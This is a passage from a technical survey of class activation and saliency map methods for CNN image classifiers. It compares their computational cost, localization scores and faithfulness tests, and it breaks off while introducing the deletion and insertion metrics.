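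*Learning to Explain* (2023) uses this idea during training. An added network, the explainer, receives an image and the original model's prediction and produces a map. The method then obscures low-scoring regions, for example by blurring them, and the explainer learns from the original model's output on the altered image, so the map is tested on the model it is meant to explain. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) point out a weakness of such methods in general. The original model was trained on whole images, so its output on partly hidden ones may be unreliable.

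### Whether a map explains better if the network uses it

The main argument for built-in maps is that they are part of the computation. A Grad-CAM map can misrepresent a network without affecting its output, whereas changing ABN's map M changes the features that the perception branch receives. Even so, M does not necessarily show what the label depended on.

A dark area in an ABN map is no evidence that the network ignored that area. *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) points out that a rule of the form 1 + attention confines the weights to the range from 1 to 2, so the network can't suppress any part of its input. A response of 10 in the darkest region of the map stays at 10 or slightly above, while a response of 4 in the brightest region rises to at most 8. The layers of the perception branch can then give the dark region more weight, and the final label may depend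 mostly on it.

The rule M · g is stricter, since values of M near 0 nearly remove a region's features. Even then, features in a cell where M is high can contain information from parts of the image where M is low, because receptive fields overlap.

Masking the image itself closes this route. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, trained one network to produce a mask and a ResNet-18 to classify the masked image:

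x_masked = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ N

Here x is the image and N is random noise with the same mean and spread of values as the image. Where M is 0, the classifier receives only noise. The same ResNet-18 also learns to classify the unmasked image, so a user can compare the two predictions. If they disagree, something outside the highlighted region probably affected the prediction for the unmasked image.

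On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 was 70.22% accurate. The new classifier scored 69.76% on whole images and 68.02% on masked ones. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, from 75.47% to 67.04% with the mask. When Formby and colleagues pasted ImageNet objects onto new backgrounds, the masked version was more accurate than the ordinary network (59.97% against 57.23%), which suggests that the mask removes some misleading background.

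Their training includes a term that pushes the mask's values towards a chosen mix of zeros and ones. Without this term, the masks for CIFAR-100 were almost uniformly white, and accuracy on masked images rose by almost eight points. Discarding information does not benefit a classifier unless the training rewards it. ABN has no such term, so its training does little to encourage a selective map.

Formby and colleagues claim only that the highlighted region is sufficient for the prediction, and warn against reading the mask as a complete account of the decision. Even this limited claim has a problem, because the mask's shape also carries information. Jethani and colleagues showed this with L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together. The selector receives the whole image and chooses which pixels the predictor may use. On images of handwritten digits, the predictor reached 96.0%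 accuracy from a single selected pixel.

One pixel can't contain enough evidence to identify a digit. The selector had classified the image itself and used the pixel's position as a code for the answer. Jethani and colleagues proved that the training objective rewards this. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution selects at most one pixel. The network uses the resulting map in its computation and predicts accurately, but the map shows almost nothing about the evidence.

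Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, extended the proof to a wider range of cases. In one of their examples, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. A selector can replace the temperature with 0 on every warm day, and the predictor learns that 0 means "warm". The temperature then looks unimportant on the days when it made the sales possible. As a remedy, they replace hidden values with random draws from the data, so that the predictor can't easily distinguish them from real values. Ideally the draws would also fit the visible values, but such draws are hard to produce, so *Hide&Seek* samples each feature separately.

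The noise that Formby and colleagues use is also random, but it looks nothing like a photograph, so the classifier can probably detect the outline of the mask. A bird-shaped outline strongly suggests the class. Their smoothness term and the training on whole images may limit how much the mask's shape encodes the class, but they don't rule it out. A similar problem could arise in ABN, because its attention branch classifies the image before M reaches the perception branch. M could then encode the predicted class as well as any information about location.

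Another approach changes the whole network so that its output breaks down into contributions from parts of the image. BagNet-33 classifies small patches separately and averages the evidence. B-cos networks use modified layers. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) explains that, for any given image, these layers reduce to a single linear transform. The weights of that transform provide the map. *B-cos Networks* (2022) reports that this transform explained the B-cos versions of networks at least as well as any post hoc method tested explained the conventional versions.

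*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) tested both designs on ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues first fine-tuned every network on images with missing patches, so that deletions would be familiar. They then divided each image into patches, deleted one at a time and measured the rank correlation between the drops in the class score and the values on the map. A correlation of 1 would mean that the map ranked the patches in the same order as the drops. The best general-purpose post hoc method on ResNet-50 reached 0.25. The B-cos version of ResNet-50 did significantly better, and BagNet-33 reached 0.797.

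BagNet's high score is unsurprising, because the network adds up contributions from separate patches, so deleting a patch mostly removes that patch's own term. Its accuracy before the fine-tuning was 64.21%, compared with 76.12% for ResNet-50. B-cos is more practical, with an accuracy of 75.88%, and a B-cos ResNet-152 with longer training reached 80.2% in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023). *B-cosification* (2024) converts existing trained networks by fine-tuning them instead of training from scratch.

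These results are the best evidence that retraining can produce a better explanation, but they come from networks whose maps account for the output by construction. Hesse and colleagues did not test ABN or any other network with an attention branch, so their results can't be used to defend the maps of such networks.

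## Computation: forward-only maps without retraining, and what each map costs

Unlike CAM, the response-based methods RISE, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM work on a trained VGG-16 without modifying or retraining it. Eigen-CAM needs only one forward pass, while the other three usually need hundreds or thousands.

### Score-CAM: feature maps as masks

Like CAM and Grad-CAM, Score-CAM adds up feature maps with one weight per channel. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, find the weights by showing the network only the parts of the image where a channel responds:

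1. Run the image through the network once and keep the feature maps A^k.
2. Upsample each feature map to the size of the image and min-max scale it, which gives a mask H^k with values from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the image X by each mask, run the result through the network and subtract the class score of a baseline image X_b: C_k = S_c(X ⊙ H^k) − S_c(X_b).
4. Turn the values C_k into weights α_k with a softmax over the channels.
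5. Compute the map ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

If three masked images score 6, 4 and 1, their channels get about 88%, 12% and 1% of the weight. The baseline doesn't change these weights, because a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. All the weights are positive, so no channel can count against the class. In the toy network, channel 2 lowers the cat score, but Score-CAM would still add its feature map to the cat map. If the feature maps are also non-negative, the final ReLU has no effect.

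Wang and colleagues found that the softmax helps separate classes. Their map for "tiger cat" also covered a dog in the same picture when they used raw scores as weights, but it picked out the cat when they applied the softmax.

Score-CAM replaces gradients because a gradient describes only small changes. One example in the paper uses each of three feature maps, with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, as a mask. The map with the highest weight raised the class score least. The two measures can therefore disagree, but this counts against Grad-CAM only if masking is the better measure, and a network's scores on partly hidden images can be unreliable.

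### Ablation-CAM: switching channels off

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, set one feature map at a time to zero and measure how far the class score falls. Feng, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Cluster-CAM*, write the weight as

α_k^c = (S_c − S_c,k) / S_c

where S_c,k is the score with channel k at zero. (The formula assumes a positive class score, since dividing by a negative one would reverse every sign.)

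In the toy network, the cat score of 1.5 falls to −0.5 without channel 1 and rises to 2 without channel 2. The Ablation-CAM weights are therefore 2/1.5 = 1.33 and −0.5/1.5 = −0.33, which give the map [[5.33, 0], [0, −0.67]] before any ReLU. The CAM for cat, [[8, 0], [0, −2]], has the same signs but different proportions. On a network that ends in GAP and a linear layer, removing channel k lowers the score by w_k^c F_k, its class weight times its mean. Ablation-CAM therefore emphasizes channels with a high mean response more than CAM does.

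The same formula makes the extra passes unnecessary on such a network, because both factors are known after the first pass. The extra passes would also gain little, since the supplement to the paper, *Ablation CAM Visual Explanations* (2020), reports that Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM perform almost the same on ResNet-50. The case for ablation is stronger on a network like VGG-16, where several nonlinear layers follow the feature maps and the gradient may not predict the effect of removing a channel.

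### Eigen-CAM: one pass and no class

Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, use only the feature maps. Arrange them as a matrix O with one row per position and one column per channel. A singular value decomposition, O = UΣVᵀ, finds the combinations of channels that account for most of the response. The map is the projection onto the first of them:

L = O V₁

For the toy network, the rows of O are (4, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 2). The first direction is (1, 0), so the map is [[4, 0], [0, 0]]. This is a reasonable map for "cat", but Eigen-CAM gives the same map for "dog", even though the top left counts against that class. The second direction gives [[0, 0], [0, 2]], which would suit "dog", but the calculation doesn't link it to that class. *CAManim* (2023) shows this failure on a photograph of a cat and a dog, where Eigen-CAM highlighted the dog when the target was the cat. A user would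 have to pick the right direction by hand, which requires knowing where the object is.

Muhammad and Yeasin present Eigen-CAM's independence from the class as a strength. VGG-16 labeled one of their photographs "dogsled" and gave "collie" a probability of only 0.133, but the Eigen-CAM map marked the collie. In other examples, an adversarial change to the image changed the label but barely changed the map. This independence is useful for finding objects, but it is a serious defect for explaining an output, because a map that stays the same when the label changes can't show why the label changed.

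### RISE: random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, need nothing from inside the network. They draw a 7×7 grid of zeros and ones at random, upsample it to 256×256 pixels with bilinear interpolation and cut out a 224×224 window at a random position. They multiply the image by this mask and record the class probability f. After N masks, the value of pixel λ is

R(λ) = 1 / (N × E[M]) × Σ_i f(X ⊙ M_i) M_i(λ)

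where M_i(λ) is the value of mask i at that pixel and E[M] is the average mask value, here 0.5. The result estimates the average class probability when the pixel is visible. Suppose the probability is 0.9 whenever a certain region is visible and 0.1 otherwise. That region gets 0.9, while a region with no influence gets 0.5, the average over all masks. An irrelevant pixel therefore does not score zero, and only the differences across the map are informative.

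The coarse grid avoids the erratic scores that masking pixels one by one can cause. It also reduces the number of possible masks, but 49 cells still allow about 560 trillion. Petsiuk and colleagues sampled 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They describe the method as "heavy in computation" and report that sampling makes some maps noisy. Halving this noise takes about four times as many masks.

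### Counting the passes

A backward pass to the pixels takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Grad-CAM's backward pass is much shorter because it stops at the last feature maps. In VGG-16, the layers after that point do only 0.8% of the network's multiplications, so Grad-CAM takes little more computation than the prediction alone. *FAME* (2026) attributes Grad-CAM's speed in a face recognition test to this short backward pass. Grad-CAM was the fastest method tested, taking 366 seconds for 700 pairs of images.

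The table counts forward and backward passes together, including the pass that produces the prediction.

| Method | Passes needed | VGG-16 (512 channels) | ResNet-50 (2,048 channels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in map (Attention Branch Network) | 1 forward, after training | 1 | 1 |
| CAM | 1 forward | 1, after retraining | 1 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1 forward, plus the decomposition | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 short backward | 2 | 2 |
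| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 50 forward, 50 backward | 100 | 100 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 to 300 points | 1 forward and 1 backward per point | 40 to 600 | 40 to 600 |
| Score-CAM | 1 forward, plus 1 per channel | 513 | 2,049 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 forward, plus 1 partial pass per channel | 513 | 2,049, or 1 with the shortcut above |
| RISE | 1 forward per mask | 4,000 | 8,000 |

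(Score-CAM's published algorithm also runs the baseline image, which adds one pass with no effect on the result.)

Neither family always needs less computation than the other. CAM and Eigen-CAM need less than any gradient-based map, but integrated gradients with 300 points takes more passes than Score-CAM on VGG-16. Pass counts are only a rough guide when comparing networks. Score-CAM needs four times as many passes on ResNet-50 as on VGG-16, but each takes about a quarter of the arithmetic, so the totals are similar.

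Ablation-CAM can take much less computation than Score-CAM, although the two look equal in the table. Ablation-CAM changes the feature maps, so a program can store them and rerun only the layers that follow, while Score-CAM has to run every masked copy of the image through the whole network. On VGG-16, 512 of these partial passes take about as much computation as four full ones. Software may not take full advantage of this. For example, the code in Hugging Face's *ablation cam*, a copy of part of the pytorch-grad-cam library, stores the output of the chosen layer but still reruns the layers before it.

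### Getting by with fewer passes

*Group-CAM* (Zhang, Rao and Yang, 2021) reduces the number of masks by combining channels. It computes Grad-CAM's weights, splits the channels into 32 groups of neighbors and adds up the weighted feature maps within each group. Each sum becomes a mask after its lowest 70% of values are removed. The parts of the image that the mask hides are replaced with a blurred version instead of black. Each mask's weight in the final map is the network's gain in confidence over a fully blurred image.

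This takes 34 forward passes and one short backward pass, compared with 2,049 forward passes for Score-CAM on ResNet-50. Using more than 32 groups adds little benefit. Zhang, Rao and Yang tested the maps on 5,000 ImageNet images by removing or restoring pixels in order of importance. The maps' combined score rose from 50.51 with one group to 54.17 with 32, but only to 54.56 with 256.

Grouping neighbors is arbitrary, since the order of channels in a layer has no meaning. Feng and colleagues instead group similar feature maps with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. With six clusters, Cluster-CAM averages the feature maps in each, masks the image with each average and records six scores. The final map uses only the clusters with the highest and lowest scores:

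L = β F_max − (1 − β) F_min

The user sets β between 0 and 1. The other four clusters don't appear in the map, and Feng and colleagues found that the heatmaps are sensitive to the number of clusters. The method saves passes, but both β and the number of clusters can change the explanation.

*gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies Score-CAM's procedure to fewer channels, using gradients to choose them. It keeps 300 of 3,072, according to Chen's page *gScoreCAM, What objects is CLIP looking at?* On CLIP, it located objects about as well as Score-CAM and ran 8 to 10 times faster, close to the tenfold cut in channels.

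Group-CAM and gScoreCAM need a backward pass, so they are gradient-based, even though most of their computation consists of forward passes. Cluster-CAM and ReciproCAM are response-based.

Byun and Lee (2024), in *ReciproCAM*, mask positions in the feature maps instead of channels. According to *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, the method keeps the responses at one position, sets all others to zero and runs the remaining layers. The resulting class score becomes that position's value in the attention map. A 7×7 grid takes 49 partial passes, regardless of the number of channels. Byun and Lee report that ReciproCAM is 148 times faster than Score-CAM, the same figure they gave in their earlier version, *Recipro-CAM* (2022).

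In the toy network, keeping only the top-left position gives a cat score of 2 × 4/4 = 2, and keeping only the bottom-right position gives −1 × 2/4 = −0.5. The map is [[2, 0], [0, −0.5]], which is the CAM divided by four. Any network that ends in GAP and a linear layer without a bias also gives a scaled CAM, provided the method records scores before the softmax. This basic form of ReciproCAM is therefore a slower way to compute CAM on a ResNet, and is useful mainly for networks that end in other layers.

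### Measured times

Three papers timed several of these methods on different graphics cards. The figures are average seconds per map:

| Method | Feng and colleagues (RTX 3070) | Zhang, Rao and Yang (2080 Ti) | Dekdegue and colleagues (1080 Ti) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.078 | 0.03 | 0.023 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.141 | – | 0.027 |
| Group-CAM | – | 0.09 | 0.479 |
| Cluster-CAM | 0.382 | – | – |
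| Ablation-CAM | 2.206 | – | – |
| Score-CAM | 4.647 | 2.46 | 3.378 |
| Fusion-CAM | – | – | 3.478 |
| RISE | – | 38.23 | – |

The last column comes from *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026), which merges a Grad-CAM map with a Score-CAM map to get better results on faithfulness tests. Score-CAM accounts for nearly all of Fusion-CAM's running time. At these speeds, maps for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 19 minutes with Grad-CAM and 47 hours with Score-CAM. RISE would take 22 days at the speed Zhang, Rao and Yang measured.

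Score-CAM was 60 to 147 times slower than Grad-CAM, which is less than the ratio of their pass counts. This is probably because a graphics card can process many masked images at once, while a single image leaves much of it idle. On a processor with less parallel capacity, the slowdown should be closer to that ratio.

The absolute times are less reliable than the methods' ranking by speed. Group-CAM took three times as long as Grad-CAM in one paper and 21 times as long in another. Dekdegue and colleagues averaged times over six sets of images, and Score-CAM took about 4 seconds on four of them but about 2 seconds on the other two. The number of passes depends on the network, not the images, so something else in the setup probably differed.

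Feng and colleagues list 256 forward passes for Score-CAM, which matches the number of channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, not the 512 in that of VGG-16. Cluster-CAM used six passes, 43 times fewer, but was only 12 times faster. At Score-CAM's time per pass, six passes would take 0.11 seconds, so most of Cluster-CAM's 0.382 seconds went to other work, presumably the clustering.

### Memory, and networks without gradients

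A forward pass can discard a layer's responses once later layers no longer need them. A backward pass uses some of this information again, such as which ReLUs were on, so the software keeps it. For one 224×224 image, the convolutional layers of VGG-16 produce 13.5 million responses, or 54 megabytes at four bytes each. A forward pass alone only has to store the responses of two neighboring layers at a time, which take at most 26 megabytes. The network's weights take about 550 megabytes, far more than either.

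The difference in memory matters more for large batches. SmoothGrad needs about 2.7 gigabytes to store responses if it processes 50 copies together, though it can also process them one by one. Grad-CAM can avoid most of the storage by recording only the computation after the last feature maps. Forward-only methods can also use a lot of memory. Score-CAM's published algorithm collects all the masked images before scoring them, and 2,048 color images of this size occupy 1.2 gigabytes. Creating and scoring the images in smaller batches avoids storing them all at once.

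Gradients are sometimes unavailable because software that runs trained networks on phones or cameras often supports only the forward pass. Many of these networks also round their weights and responses to save space, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Eshghi and colleagues name use after deployment as one of the main purposes of gradient-free methods. Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM still need access to the feature maps, though, and Ablation-CAM and ReciproCAM must also be able to change them.

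None of the four methods works with an online service that returns only class probabilities. RISE does, because it only requires submitting images and reading the scores. Petsiuk and colleagues also applied it to a captioning network, using the probability of the next word as the score. Each mask requires one query, so 8,000 masks at a tenth of a second each would take more than 13 minutes if the service handles them one at a time.

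## Locality: how finely, selectively and completely maps place evidence

How well a map places evidence depends on its resolution, selectivity and coverage. Resolution is how small a region the map can single out, selectivity is how well it separates the evidence for one class from the evidence for another, and coverage is how much of the object it marks. Improving one often makes another worse, so a finer map isn't always a better one. Extra computation doesn't guarantee finer detail either. For example, RISE runs a network thousands of times but builds its map from masks on a 7×7 grid, while a plain gradient map takes two passes and has a value for every pixel.

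### Resolution

A CAM or Grad-CAM map from the last layer of a ResNet-50 has a 7×7 grid, which limits how tightly it can outline a small object in a 224×224-pixel image. If only one cell is active, bilinear interpolation makes the heatmap fade evenly from the center of that cell to zero at the centers of its neighbors, 32 pixels away. A box around the pixels above 20% of the peak, a cutoff many papers use, is then about 51 pixels wide. An object 24 pixels wide fills at most 22% of that box. With a 14×14 grid, the box shrinks to about 26 pixels wide, and the same object can fill 88% of it.

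Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps are less selective. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM's maps get worse in earlier layers because the features there respond to small local patterns and carry less meaning. An edge detector, for example, responds to the outlines of both cats and dogs.

### Selectivity and Guided Grad-CAM

A sharp map can be nearly useless for telling classes apart. Selvaraju and colleagues computed guided backpropagation maps of a photograph of a cat and a dog for the classes "tiger cat" and "boxer", and the two maps looked very similar. Grad-CAM highlighted only the cat for "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer", though the outlines were blurry.

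Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map to try to combine the detail of the first with the selectivity of the second. Wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero, the product is zero, so the dog disappears from the map for the cat. In a test using photographs with two labeled categories, 43 crowd workers saw a map for one category and said which one it depicted. They were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. Guessing would be right half the time, so the combination is clearly more selective, but the workers still chose the wrong category in nearly four cases out of ten.

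The Guided Grad-CAM map also highlights the cat's stripes, which Selvaraju and colleagues consider important for predicting "tiger cat". But all of the map's fine detail, including the stripes, comes from guided backpropagation, so the stripes are poor evidence of what the network used.

Much of the selectivity of CAM-style maps may come from negative weights. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) used four trained networks and photographs of birds and pets. Shu turned individual channels back into pictures and added these up using the classifier's weights for a class. The sum over channels with positive weights and the sum over channels with negative weights each contained both the animal and the background. When Shu added the two sums, the result was much more concentrated on the animal, because content common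 to all the channels largely canceled out.

Shu's pictures reconstruct the image, so the result may not fully apply to heatmaps. If it does, methods that use only positive weights or gradients, such as Score-CAM and LayerCAM, lose some of this cancellation.

### Coverage

Negative weights can also erase part of the object. Suppose a photograph has one cell with a cat's head, one with its body and one with a dog. A "cat" channel responds with 3, 1 and 1 in these cells, and a "fur" channel with 0, 2 and 2. If the channels' weights for the class "cat" are 2 and −1, the map is 6, 0 and 0, which removes the cat's body along with the dog. Setting the negative weight to zero gives 6, 2 and 2, which restores both.

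Eshghi and colleagues' method, *Rethinking CAM*, removes negative weights for this reason. It also changes the pooling step, because global average pooling (GAP) can give too much weight to channels that respond in only a small area.

The trade-off isn't strict. Finer-CAM subtracts the evidence for a similar class, which should leave only the distinguishing parts of an object, yet Eshghi and colleagues report that it improved localization scores on photographs of birds and cars.

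Training also affects coverage. Zhou and colleagues tested their argument that average pooling encourages a network to respond to the whole object. Their rebuilt GoogLeNet had a top-5 localization error of 43.00% on ImageNet with GAP, compared with 45.26% with max pooling. The two versions classified images about equally well, so the difference probably reflects coverage. Later methods try to produce broader maps. Hide-and-Seek hides random patches of the training images so that the network can't always rely on the most distinctive part. ACoL erases the strongest region from the feature maps and trains another classifier on what remains.

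### Three localization scores

To compute box overlap, researchers keep the part of a map above a cutoff and draw a box around the largest connected region. The score is the intersection over union of this box and the annotated one, and a score of at least 0.5 usually counts as a success. If the annotation is a mask instead of a box, they can compare the pixels directly.

The pointing game, which came from the excitation backprop paper, checks only whether the map's highest value falls on the object. Energy in the box is the share of the map's total value that falls inside:

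E = Σ_(i,j) in box L(i, j) / Σ_(i,j) L(i, j)

(Shu squares the values first, which gives strong regions more influence.)

The scores can rank the same maps differently. Take a grid of 16 cells, four of which contain the object:

| Map | Values on the object | Nonzero values elsewhere | Overlap at a cutoff of 20% | Pointing game | Energy on the object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 1, 0, 0, 0 | None | 0.25 | Hit | 100% |
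| Broad | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67 | Hit | 77% |
| Stray peak | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1 | 0.80 | Miss | 78% |

The narrow map has a perfect energy score although it misses three quarters of the object. Only the overlap score accounts for coverage, but it depends on the cutoff. When the cutoff is 60% of the peak, the broad map's overlap rises to 1, overtaking that of the map with the stray peak.

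### CAM, Grad-CAM and pixel gradients on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues compared CAM with the pixel gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues on three kinds of network. They counted a result as correct only if both the label and the box were right.

| Network | Map | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | Pixel gradients | 61.31% | 50.55% |
| GoogLeNet, unmodified (7×7 grid) | CAM | 60.09% | 49.34% |
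| GoogLeNet, rebuilt (14×14 grid) | CAM | 56.40% | 43.00% |
| VGG | Pixel gradients | 61.12% | 51.46% |
| VGG, rebuilt | CAM | 57.20% | 45.14% |
| AlexNet | Pixel gradients | 65.17% | 52.64% |
| AlexNet, rebuilt | CAM | 67.19% | 52.16% |
| AlexNet, rebuilt with two more layers | CAM | 63.75% | 49.53% |

CAM usually performed better, but it led by only 1.2 points on the unmodified GoogLeNet. Most of its advantage with GoogLeNet came from rebuilding the network with a finer grid.

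On AlexNet, pixel gradients had a lower top-1 localization error than CAM on the basic rebuilt network, because the rebuilt network got more labels wrong. Among correctly labeled images, the box was also right in 67% for CAM and 61% for pixel gradients (localization accuracy divided by classification accuracy).

The same calculation changes the comparison between CAM and Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a top-1 localization error of 56.51% for Grad-CAM on an ordinary VGG-16 and 57.20% for CAM on the rebuilt version. At top-5, CAM had the lower error, 45.14% against 46.41%. Among images with the correct top-1 label, the box was right 64% of the time for CAM and 62% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's narrow lead at top-1 therefore came from keeping the more accurate classifier, which is a practical benefit but not evidence of a better map. The two methods also used different cutoffs, 20% of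 the peak for CAM and 15% for Grad-CAM.

Contrastive excitation backprop had the highest top-1 error on VGG-16, at 70.92%. It also scored lower than Grad-CAM, 60.30% against 70.58%, in a version of the pointing game that allowed for rejecting classes absent from the image.

How researchers draw the boxes can matter more than which map they use. On the ImageNet test set, Zhou and colleagues reduced CAM's top-5 error from 42.9% to 37.1% without changing the maps. They took a tight and a loose box from the map of each of the two most likely classes, and a loose box from the third. This 5.8-point gain was larger than CAM's original 3.5-point lead over pixel gradients.

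### How cutoffs and tuning distorted the comparisons

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe et al., 2020) examined methods that locate objects using networks trained only on image labels. Many papers had used a fixed cutoff of 20%. According to *MinMaxCAM* (2021), Choe and colleagues objected that the best cutoff depends on the dataset, the network and the method, so a fixed one favors some methods over others.

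Others chose the cutoff in ways that were hard to reproduce. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), an extended version of the work, lists one method whose cutoff was chosen by looking at a few results and another whose cutoff was chosen by grid search. Some papers had chosen settings by their performance on the test set, which lets object locations influence a method that is supposed to learn without them.

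Choe and colleagues proposed three changes:

- For boxes, MaxBoxAcc reports accuracy at the cutoff that works best. A stricter version, MaxBoxAccV2, averages the results for required overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and considers every box the map produces.
- For masks, PxAP measures pixel precision and recall at all cutoffs and takes the area under the resulting curve. Precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map marks.
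- Every method gets the same fixed number of images with known object locations for choosing its settings.

Under these rules, they found no significant progress beyond the original CAM, even among methods designed to improve coverage, such as Hide-and-Seek and ACoL. A simple model trained directly on the images with known locations did better than any of the methods they tested. Much of the apparent progress since 2016 had come from tuning.

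Even the new measures use some location labels. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022) objects that finding the best cutoff on the test set violates the premise of learning from image labels alone, and uses separate images for its evaluation.

The choice of settings has an even larger effect. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) used validation images to select settings for the same method, CAM on a ResNet-50, in two ways. On the bird dataset CUB, CAM's MaxBoxAcc was 70.40% when the settings were selected using annotated boxes and 29.37% when they were selected by classification accuracy. On ImageNet the figures were 64.06% and 46.83%. A network that classifies birds well may rely on a small distinctive part of the bird and so produce poor boxes.

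### Forward-pass and backward-pass methods in histology

Rony and colleagues, who call the two families bottom-up and top-down, compared 15 forward-pass methods with five relatives of Grad-CAM on images of tissue. GlaS contains colon tissue, in which the task is to find glands. CAMELYON16 contains lymph node tissue with breast cancer metastases. They also trained a U-Net, a segmentation network, on full masks to show what is achievable. The figures are average PxAP, in percent:

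| Dataset | Forward-pass methods | Backward-pass methods | U-Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GlaS | 60.65 | 69.08 | 96.2 |
| CAMELYON16 | 41.09 | 32.80 | 82.9 |

Gradient-based methods score higher than response-based methods on GlaS and lower on CAMELYON16, and both score far below the U-Net. Rony and colleagues suggest that convolutional responses suit the common patterns in GlaS and that gradients suit the irregular shapes in CAMELYON16, but their results show the opposite.

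Part of the reversal comes from which methods are in each group. The forward-pass group includes MAXMIN and NEGEV, which were designed for histology and scored 69.6 and 58.9 on CAMELYON16. Without them, the group's average falls to 37.5 and its lead shrinks from 8.3 points to 4.7.

Training may account for more. On GlaS with ResNet-50, CAM scored 64.4 and Grad-CAM 70.0, although the two maps should differ only by a ReLU and a constant factor. Rony and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each method, and during that search they judged localization on only six annotated images for GlaS and ten for CAMELYON16. An earlier version of the survey compared the two methods on ResNet-18 using the Dice index, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. CAM scored 68.43 and Grad-CAM 68.48 on GlaS, and they scored 65.06 and 65.18 on CAMELYON16. These scores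 are nearly equal, as expected from the mathematics, which suggests that most of the later difference came from how the networks were trained and selected.

More recent work often uses the map as a starting point. In 2025, Guichemerre and colleagues tested PixelCAM on the same two datasets. PixelCAM learns to classify pixels from rough labels taken from an existing map. They used maps from both families, including Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and NEGEV.

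### Are gradient maps precise but incomplete?

Pixel gradients and Grad-CAM both need a backward pass, but pixel gradients show fine detail, while Grad-CAM's maps are as coarse and smooth as CAM's. The common generalization that gradient maps are precise but incomplete, while forward-only maps are broad but smooth, therefore does not hold for Grad-CAM.

The share of a map's energy inside the box doesn't separate the families either. The 2026 review by Eshghi and colleagues discusses an ImageNet comparison from the paper that introduced LIFT-CAM, which estimates each channel's contribution relative to a reference value. LIFT-CAM had the largest share. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which use only forward passes, also beat Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. But the review classes LIFT-CAM as gradient-based, so the best and worst results both came from that family. The ranking also doesn't measure coverage,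 since a narrow map can have a perfect score.

For pixel gradients, one large comparison contradicts the generalization. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested six methods on eight sets of images with two convolutional networks. Integrated gradients overlapped more with the annotated regions than Grad-CAM in all 16 cases, but Grad-CAM did better in 13 of the 16 on the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest pixel falls in the annotated region. For photographs labeled by gender, for example, integrated gradients on ResNet-18 had an overlap of 0.344 against Grad-CAM's 0.130, but its peak fell in the right region 21% of the time, against 31% for Grad-CAM. The pixel map was more complete, but its peak was less precise. This can happen when a map is scattered, because many weak values may cover the object while the highest pixel lies elsewhere.

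RISE also had more overlap than Grad-CAM in all 16 cases, which fits the idea that forward-only maps are broad. These figures need some caution because, according to the paper's discussion, Grad-CAM tends to identify relevant regions in the medical images better than the other methods, but in the results table it has the lowest overlap of the six methods on both medical datasets.

The generalization fits Grad-CAM's relatives better, at least on GlaS. Rony and colleagues measured the share of gland pixels and the share of background pixels above the cutoff, each averaged over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. This equals the map's average brightness in each region. Their results for Grad-CAM and ACoL are identical in every cell, as are those for GAP and CAM, so at least some of these entries must be errors. Across the other four gradient-based methods, the average was 21% on the glands and 10% on the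 background, compared with 44% and 37% for the other convolutional forward-pass methods. The gradient-based maps covered less of the glands but separated them from the background better.

Deep MIL is an exception. It uses only a forward pass but produced even sparser maps, averaging 11% and 5%. The choice of network can affect the maps as much as the choice of method. On CAMELYON16, Grad-CAM++ averaged 71% on the tumors and 44% on the background with VGG-16, but only 5% and 3% with ResNet-50, which is close to a blank map.

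## Faithfulness: which maps track what the network used

Most tests of faithfulness change the image according to the map and measure how the network's output changes. Others change the network and check whether the map changes too.

### Deletion, insertion, average drop and average increase

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed deletion and insertion in the same paper as RISE. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the highest values on the map. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of the class probability p as the changed fraction t goes from 0 to 1:

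Deletion = ∫₀¹ p(image without its top fraction t) dt

Insertion = ∫₀¹ p(only the top fraction t of the image) dt

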